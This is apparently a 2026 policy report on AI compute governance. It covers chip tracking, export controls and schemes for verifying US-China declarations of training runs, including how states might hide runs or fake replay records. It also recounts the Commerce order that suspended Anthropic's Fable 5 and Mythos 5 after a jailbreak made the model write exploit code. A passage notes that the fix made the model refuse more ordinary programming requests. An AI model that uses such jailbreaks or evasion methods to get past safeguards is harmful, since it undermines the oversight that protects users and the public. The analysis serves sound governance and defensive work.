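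Using the software was voluntary at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because operators with something to hide could decline. In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia to use it. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Of the millions of chips in use, the software covers more than 100,000 so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but it has not said what will happen to customers who refuse.

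### Objections to the controls

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposes compulsory tracking. SIA (2026) called the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act costly, untested and possibly infeasible, and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. Nine months later, Nvidia decided to require similar software, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible. Nvidia offers the software free, so the direct cost to customers is small. But it has not shown that the software can withstand a determined smuggler, and someone will have to pay for staff to investigate suspicious results.

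Customers also worry that a tracking system could give outsiders a way into their computers. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies having. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts consulted by Reuters said location checks need not make a chip less secure. A timing test requires only that the chip sign a number, and Nvidia's program cannot switch a chip off. A remote off switch would be much riskier, because anyone who stole its credentials could shut down a hospital's servers or an entire data centre.

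SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The rule was meant to stop some of this business, and some may return once BIS grants licences. Other losses would fall on companies with no Chinese customers, especially in the five countries where every sale to a buyer without an American parent now needs a licence.

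The hardest objection to assess is that controls encourage China to make its own chips. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, domestic manufacturers such as Huawei gain customers and money for research. SemiAnalysis expects the new rule to push Chinese developers to train more of their models at home. Supporters of controls reply that China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the American restrictions, and would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. They also argue that Chinese companies would not pay smugglers for Nvidia chips if domestic ones were good enough.

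Both sides may be right, because controls can slow Chinese AI developers now and strengthen Chinese chipmakers later. The outcome depends largely on whether those chipmakers can get advanced manufacturing equipment. The defence bill is also due to include the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling such equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). H200 sales might have shown whether Chinese companies would buy fewer domestic chips if they could get better ones, but none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

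## Checking data centres under an international agreement

Export controls rest on one government's authority over its own companies. Two rival states have no such authority over each other, so they would need inspections that both accept on their own territory. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each would have to declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and let monitors check it. The agreement would give each government warning of what the other was building, without limiting how powerful models become. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, thinks both might want this as long as neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that did expect one would rather keep its plans secret.

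Suppose the two states set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the three American state laws. On H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their rated speed, a run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. A state could conceal it by describing it as something else, by leaving it out of the records of a declared data centre, or by using a data centre it never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a check for each method, and another for agreements that also set standards for the models. A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be discovered, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check.

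The study, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six "layers" of verification, any one of which could in principle cover all the checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

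### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors could start counting AI chips without any new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system in which each state lists its data centres and the AI chips in them. Inspectors visit, compare a random sample of chips with the list, and install cameras and exit controls so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed between visits. They can also study a building's design and visit during construction to rule out hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. Scher and Thiergart estimated that states could set up a chip register in less than a year if they wanted one.

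New chips are easier to track than old ones because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced kinds. Arms control offers a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. But many of the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, so an agreement between the United States and China would need help from Taiwan's government, which China does not recognise.

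Millions of chips are already in use, and nobody kept a central record of where they went. To declare its chips honestly, China would also have to list the smuggled ones, which SemiAnalysis estimates could amount to a million H100s.

Analysts could combine several kinds of evidence to look for undeclared data centres. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, enough for roughly 100,000 American homes, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite and infrared images. Suppliers' records show who bought cooling systems and networking gear. Auditors can check whether a company's spending fits its declared activities. Avoiding detection by one method can make a state easier to detect by another. For example, a state that sank a data centre in the sea to hide it from satellites would probably have to hire one of the few companies that have built undersea data centres, and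 employees there might disclose the project.

Using many small sites would be a more practical way to hide. Twenty data centres with 5,000 H100s each would draw about 7 megawatts apiece, which is not unusual, and the world has tens of thousands of data centres. If the twenty could work together as efficiently as one large site, they would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore trust tracking chips more than searching for buildings. They think a search might be enough if states worried only about sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

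Inspectors would also have less time to detect violations than in the nuclear case. Early safeguards missed undeclared nuclear plants, but Baker notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) that each of the weapons programmes behind them was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Those programmes took years, whereas a hidden training run could finish within a month, and its owners could then copy the model.

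A secret project still needs staff, and any of them could inform on it. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in papers on well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 0.94

or 94 per cent. For a team of 20, it would be only 18 per cent. A government would pick loyal people, watch them and keep the team small, and this will get easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them, and that programmes offer anonymity and rewards. In interviews, inspectors could also look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts. Better lie detectors would help,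 but the study doesn't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

### Finding out what declared chips are doing

The most direct evidence of what a chip has computed would come from the chip itself. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting without approved software. That software could then sign a record of every job, showing which code and data produced which model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a machine run an agreed program on data its operators can't see. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have introduced or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic.

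These features have a mixed record against skilled attackers. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. An international agreement would also require China to trust chips designed by Nvidia and the United States to trust chips designed by Huawei, a problem ordinary customers don't have. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

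Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the existing machines. One such device, a network tap, copies the data passing between servers. The links between servers carry around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrived. Links between individual chips carry about ten times as much. Tapping those would reveal more, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine.

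A simpler method is to use power meters and similar sensors. Inspectors would estimate from the readings how much computing the chips have done and check that the declared jobs add up to the total. The estimate is rough, because a chip may use anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its capacity, and power use is an imprecise measure of useful work.

Like nuclear accountancy, this method gets less sensitive as the quantities grow. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 8 per cent of them. Inspectors can rule out a hidden run if they can account for 95 per cent of the hours, but not if they can account for only 90 per cent. For a country with a million H100s, the same run would need only 0.8 per cent of the hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent. American companies have several times that many chips.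 The two states would need either very precise sensors or a higher threshold. Baker and colleagues expect sensors and taps to suit only agreements that can tolerate a fairly wide margin of error.

### Replaying a sample of jobs

Inspectors also have to confirm that the declared jobs took place as described. During training, developers regularly save snapshots of the weights. An inspector can pick two consecutive snapshots at random, start from the first, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the second.

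Suppose a data centre declares *n* jobs, of which *k* have a false description, and inspectors replay *m* chosen at random. If every replay of a false job exposes it, the chance of catching at least one is 1 minus the chance that all *m* are honest. With 20 jobs, 3 of them false, and 5 replays, that is

1 − (17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17 × 13/16) ≈ 0.60

or 60 per cent. When there are many jobs, the chance is roughly 1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)^*m*, which depends on the share of false jobs rather than on their number. If 1 per cent are false, 300 replays give a 95 per cent chance of catching one, whether the data centre declared 10,000 jobs or a million.

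A large training run recorded as a single job would be much harder to find, because a sample of 300 replays from 10,000 jobs would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors should therefore divide the declared work into pieces of equal chip-hours before sampling. At the site with 100,000 chips, a disguised run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then make up 8 per cent of the year's pieces if the chips were always busy, and 36 replays would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a replay recognised a false piece only half the time, the chance of detecting the run would be 77 per cent. A job missing from the records can't be selected for replay, so inspectors would still need to account for chip-hours.

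Developers could also try to cheat the replay check by submitting "training" code that learns nothing and overwrites the weights with values computed earlier, or by joining records from different runs into one. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of data, and by checking that each snapshot shows signs of having memorised the data it has just processed. But they can't fix the order of data in advance when a model generates its own data during training. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. Even when a developer is honest, the replay won't match the original run perfectly, because the same program can give slightly different results on the same hardware, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept.

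### Protecting the inspected party's secrets

To replay a job, inspectors need the weights, code and data that AI companies guard most closely. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, proposes a way for them to use this information without taking it away:

1. Network taps record what goes in and out of the chips and compute a hash of each record. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record and does not reveal what the record contains.
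2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The data centre's owner keeps the records.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching records into a sealed room with no connection to the outside. If anyone has altered a record, its hash no longer matches.
4. Computers in the room replay the jobs and release only an answer in a format agreed beforehand, which could be as short as "pass" or "fail".

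The two sides would still have to agree on whose computers to use. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, decades of arms-control talks between the United States and Russia never produced a chip design that both sides could trust, although each felt safe with its own. Cankaya proposes running the same calculation on separate devices and comparing the results, so that neither side has to rely on a chip made by the other. Guards and sensors would check that nothing leaves the room by other routes, such as radio signals. The target cost is less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

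False alarms are a bigger problem than the cost. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even if only one in a million produced a mismatch by accident, inspectors would face a few alarms every day, and a mismatch caused by a software fault or a stray cosmic ray can look like cheating. Treating every mismatch as a breach would soon destroy the agreement, but inspectors who got used to ignoring mismatches could miss real cheating. The parties would need to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive enquiries that ends with a decision on whether the mismatch was an error or deceit.

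### What is ready and what is not

Baker and colleagues say that states could, with little preparation, use the three layers that rely on people. The technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress on a list of problems, for which the study gives no dates. The times in the table are Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 estimates for these or closely related devices.

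| Layer | Evidence of an undeclared run | Readiness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job | Present in some chips, but probably not secure against a state | At least 2 years for secure location reports, then over a year to replace enough old chips |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Needs development; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | 1 to 2 years for a related add-on device, plus a year to make and fit it |
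| Sensors | Power use that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Needs development; the analysis is unsolved | No specific estimate |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Usable now | Little preparation |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Usable now | Little preparation |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked files | In use for other purposes | None |

The first of these periods has just ended. Nvidia's tracking software can now estimate where a chip is, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a government with physical control of the chip. Cankaya aims for a system of taps that states could install within weeks or months using parts already on the market, but the system exists only as a draft.

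Until the missing technology is available, physical access can partly substitute for it. Inspectors can read the serial numbers of chips whose location can't be verified remotely, and leave a camera behind. If nobody can tell from outside whether chips are training a model or answering users' questions, inspectors can limit the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside.

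Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips can block large training runs while still letting the chips answer questions, because training moves far more data. When several groups train a model the size of Llama 3.1 together, each typically has to share about 810 gigabytes of adjustments after every step. Over a line limited to 10 megabits per second, that would take seven and a half days, and a training run has many thousands of steps. The same line could carry 100,000 words of answers per second. A group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 60 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers can compress the adjustments or share them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. But inspectors could enforce it by looking at cables and switches, without seeing any code.

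### Borrowing from the IAEA

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states could have an AI counterpart. Krawec considers how complex each tool would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would want it, and how soon it could start.

Of the three tools discussed in detail, the IAEA's database of public information transfers best to AI. Software searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day, and analysts correct the results. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reporting comes next. States sometimes tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore, and AI companies already publish some information about their models' abilities and risks.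 Whether the companies publish more depends on their goodwill or on the threat of legislation. The full inventory of material at a plant transfers least well. Its AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, and no international body has the power to demand one.

For the agreement between the United States and China, inspectors would need almost the reverse of this order. A hardware inventory is the starting point for every other check. A public database might reveal a building site, but it would rarely show what the chips inside were computing. Scher and Thiergart rate a chip register as highly feasible because they assume that governments want an agreement, whereas Krawec rates the inventory under today's conditions, with no agreement in place. The IAEA compares what states report with what inspectors measure and what outsiders publish, and this practice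 would be useful in either case.

### Who inspects, and how

In April 2026, researchers in a two-day online "sprint" run by Uppsala University analysed a database of 99 verification provisions in just over 30 arms agreements from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that 58 of the 61 provisions in two-party treaties rely on the parties to inspect each other. In treaties with more parties, 47 per cent of the provisions rely on an international institution. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run all the time, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

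The figures cover treaty provisions, not inspections carried out, and some of the groups are small. Chennery and colleagues report that institutions handle 9 of the 13 provisions for challenging a suspected cheat, but such a power has gone unused for decades under the chemical weapons treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose that unusual readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

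An agreement between the United States and China would fit neither pattern well. It would have two parties but would need the continuous remote monitoring that institutions usually run. Daley suggests a technical office under joint control. Staffing it could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

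### Would better monitoring make agreement easier?

Daley argues that checking data centres could make agreement harder. Someone who checks a training run may also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this trade-off between transparency and security as present in every monitored agreement, but more severe in some than in others. With AI, analysts can combine harmless-looking records with data on hiring, power use and shipments, and can re-examine the stored records years later with better tools. A state that fears this will hand over less information. The other side is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the fear of spying worse.

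The MIRI design shows how verification demands can grow. The agreement in Daley's example requires only the total compute of each run, but Cankaya considers such totals too coarse to stop covert development and wants evidence of every pass of data through a model.

Others think politics matters more than the quality of the monitoring. Panda and McKeon, the nuclear-policy analysts who want technical work to begin early, advise against planning only for the worst case. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provide for verification. START I scored 59 and New START 57, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but the paper attributes the exceptions more to political conditions than to the level of danger. Washington and Moscow, for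 example, had equal reasons to demand strict checks and equal means to carry them out.

The authors chose the weights behind the scores, and the comparison can't separate the effects of politics from those of technology. Missiles are easier to count than germs, so strict checks were also more practical for missiles. Daley thinks this difference made the political disputes over the biological treaty harder to settle. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it, in which case political will is partly a result of good monitoring.

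The United States and the Soviet Union accepted more intrusive inspections over time, which is evidence that this spiral is not inevitable. They could do so partly because inspectors could count covered warheads without seeing their design. Chip counts and cable limits similarly reveal little about a company's methods. These checks need no new technology, so the main obstacle is probably a lack of political will. Replays, however, involve the most valuable secrets, and their technical problems would remain even if both presidents wanted an agreement.

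Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but not across a whole system under attack by a hostile state.

### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, but they have not agreed to declare training runs. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that Bessent wanted an "incident line" between the two governments. The next step would be to agree on how to handle threats such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons.

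After President Donald Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping later that week, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Incident reports are also a much weaker safeguard than advance notice of training runs, because they come after something has gone wrong and each government decides for itself whether to send them.

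In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would make it easier to define what a declaration should contain. But at the September summit, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In such a situation, Daley expects the leading country to see little benefit in giving warning.

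Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions neither a published text nor a means of checking compliance. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order to attack.

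Even a precisely worded agreement would be hard to verify, because physical measurements can't confirm how a model will behave, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out. Inspectors could check for a button that a human has to press before a weapon fires, but they couldn't tell whether that person would have time to think first, or whether a software update had removed the requirement after the inspection.

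## Restricting access to a model by government order

A government can restrict a model hosted by one of its own companies without a treaty. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. Within hours, Anthropic switched off its two most capable models for customers everywhere.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop people from using it to attack computers. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

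Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under its central demand, quoted in News Times (2026), the company needed a licence until further notice to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for all customers. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

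On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, so they and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access to it the next day.

### Two accounts of the danger

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used one to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

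In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) gives the government's position as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI: officials asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the controls came within two hours of the refusal (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

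Lutnick's letter also cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain which military uses he had in mind. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, the Commerce Department's export-licensing bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, was responsible for such evaluations.

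Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything.

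More than 100 security experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese developers were only months behind (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic*).

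If Anthropic's comparisons are accurate, this jailbreak gave an attacker little, but they don't show whether other jailbreaks could do more. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely. An official could reasonably see one gap in those safeguards as a sign of others. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, but it expected someone to find one eventually. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its findings but published them, while the government did not publish its evaluation.

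### What changed before the order ended

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks suspicious ones. Fable's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. The new one also targeted Amazon's technique, which Anthropic says it stops in more than 99 per cent of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The change made Fable refuse more ordinary programming requests.

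A 99 per cent success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Repeated attempts would also be conspicuous, and the company keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to look for such patterns.

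Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time. When the controls ended, he said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

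The published changes concerned what Fable would answer and what Anthropic would share with the government. None checked who was using the model, although the legal basis for the order was the risk of foreign use. If officials were satisfied with a filter, they could in principle have ordered Anthropic to install one and left the model running. Sacks's account suggests that they tried and failed to get a voluntary fix, in which case the shutdown may have persuaded the company. Outsiders can't tell, because the department never published a test for lifting the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked for a test and the name of whoever would decide in a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

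### The legal tools

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that it also doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sold chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the earlier letters concerned specific buyers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

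Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation against people from every country. The second was a provision of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. The House members asked whether the department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they understood the law to require.

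The order applied inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is legally the same as sending it to Canada. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign.

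### Is using a model an export?

When someone uses Fable, their request goes to a server and an answer comes back, but the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release of the model is a stretch. BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Its earlier advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion.

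Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation likewise shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

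Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer containing a working exploit might qualify as technology, and the user certainly receives it. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models as the controlled items and did not mention individual answers.

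A control on the weights alone would have had a stronger legal basis. It would have affected foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards, but not customers, who never receive the weights.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its litigation software on Fable. It sued over losing access on 23 June in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company claimed that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export control law, and that Fable counted as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court did not settle the question. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could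 shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The legal question therefore remains open, and BIS has kept expanding its use of these letters. WilmerHale notes that the November rule on renting chips contains a new "is informed" provision, which lets BIS impose licence requirements on individual companies for specified items.

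### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic would have had to identify foreign nationals among what it described as hundreds of millions of people. R Street, a think tank that opposed the order, notes that people sign up with an email address without being asked their nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, but users can disguise it with a virtual private network. Even an accurate location would not reliably show whether someone was barred from using Fable, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, such as a French tourist in New York.

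Checking passports would be more accurate but slow. If 100 million people submitted documents and the check had a 1 per cent error rate, it would misclassify a million people. Some would be Americans who lost access, and others would be foreigners whose use put the company in breach. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, as Legion's customers did, so the developer may not know who they are. Even a perfect check would not stop an American from forwarding the model's answers to someone abroad.

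The exemption of 26 June was easier to apply because it named organisations. Anthropic could match a customer's account to a list, and each organisation already knew who its employees were. But such a list works only for a limited release, and everyone who isn't on it loses access, including most Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on users' nationality.

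### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to make government review of new models voluntary. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of Executive Order 14409. It told agencies to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations.
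2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models pass the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure protect their systems.

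The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers could decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find every risk, and that hackers might target the sensitive model details the government collects.

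The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. But it preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and Commerce relied on such powers ten days later. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer bypassed the order's process, and that the industry now knew this. A developer may still decline a review, but must now consider what happened to Anthropic.

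### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next company to accept limits on a new model. Two White House offices asked it to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

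OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and expected it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer. On 26 June, it released the model to about 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said such a process should not become the long-term default, according to DW.

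By 8 July, the administration had lifted the limits. A White House official objected to the suggestion that it had approved the wider release, telling Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that "no such permission is required or granted". That was formally correct, but OpenAI received the request while its rival's models were offline under an order that carried criminal penalties. Its agreement is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary system would work without a threat.

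### The secret framework

The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August and decided not to publish it. Officials showed it to selected companies but did not let them scan or photograph it. Companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers complained that they didn't know the rules, according to Fortune (2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still had not released the framework as of 10 September.

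According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". During the review, developers must store the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

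The framework excludes open-weight models, which spares their developers a delay. But a review before release matters most for these models, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

Part of the process could reasonably be kept secret. A developer who knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials fear most. A Semafor column adds that the main value of the reviews may be to give the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The column also suggests there may be little to hide yet, because the science of testing models is so young.

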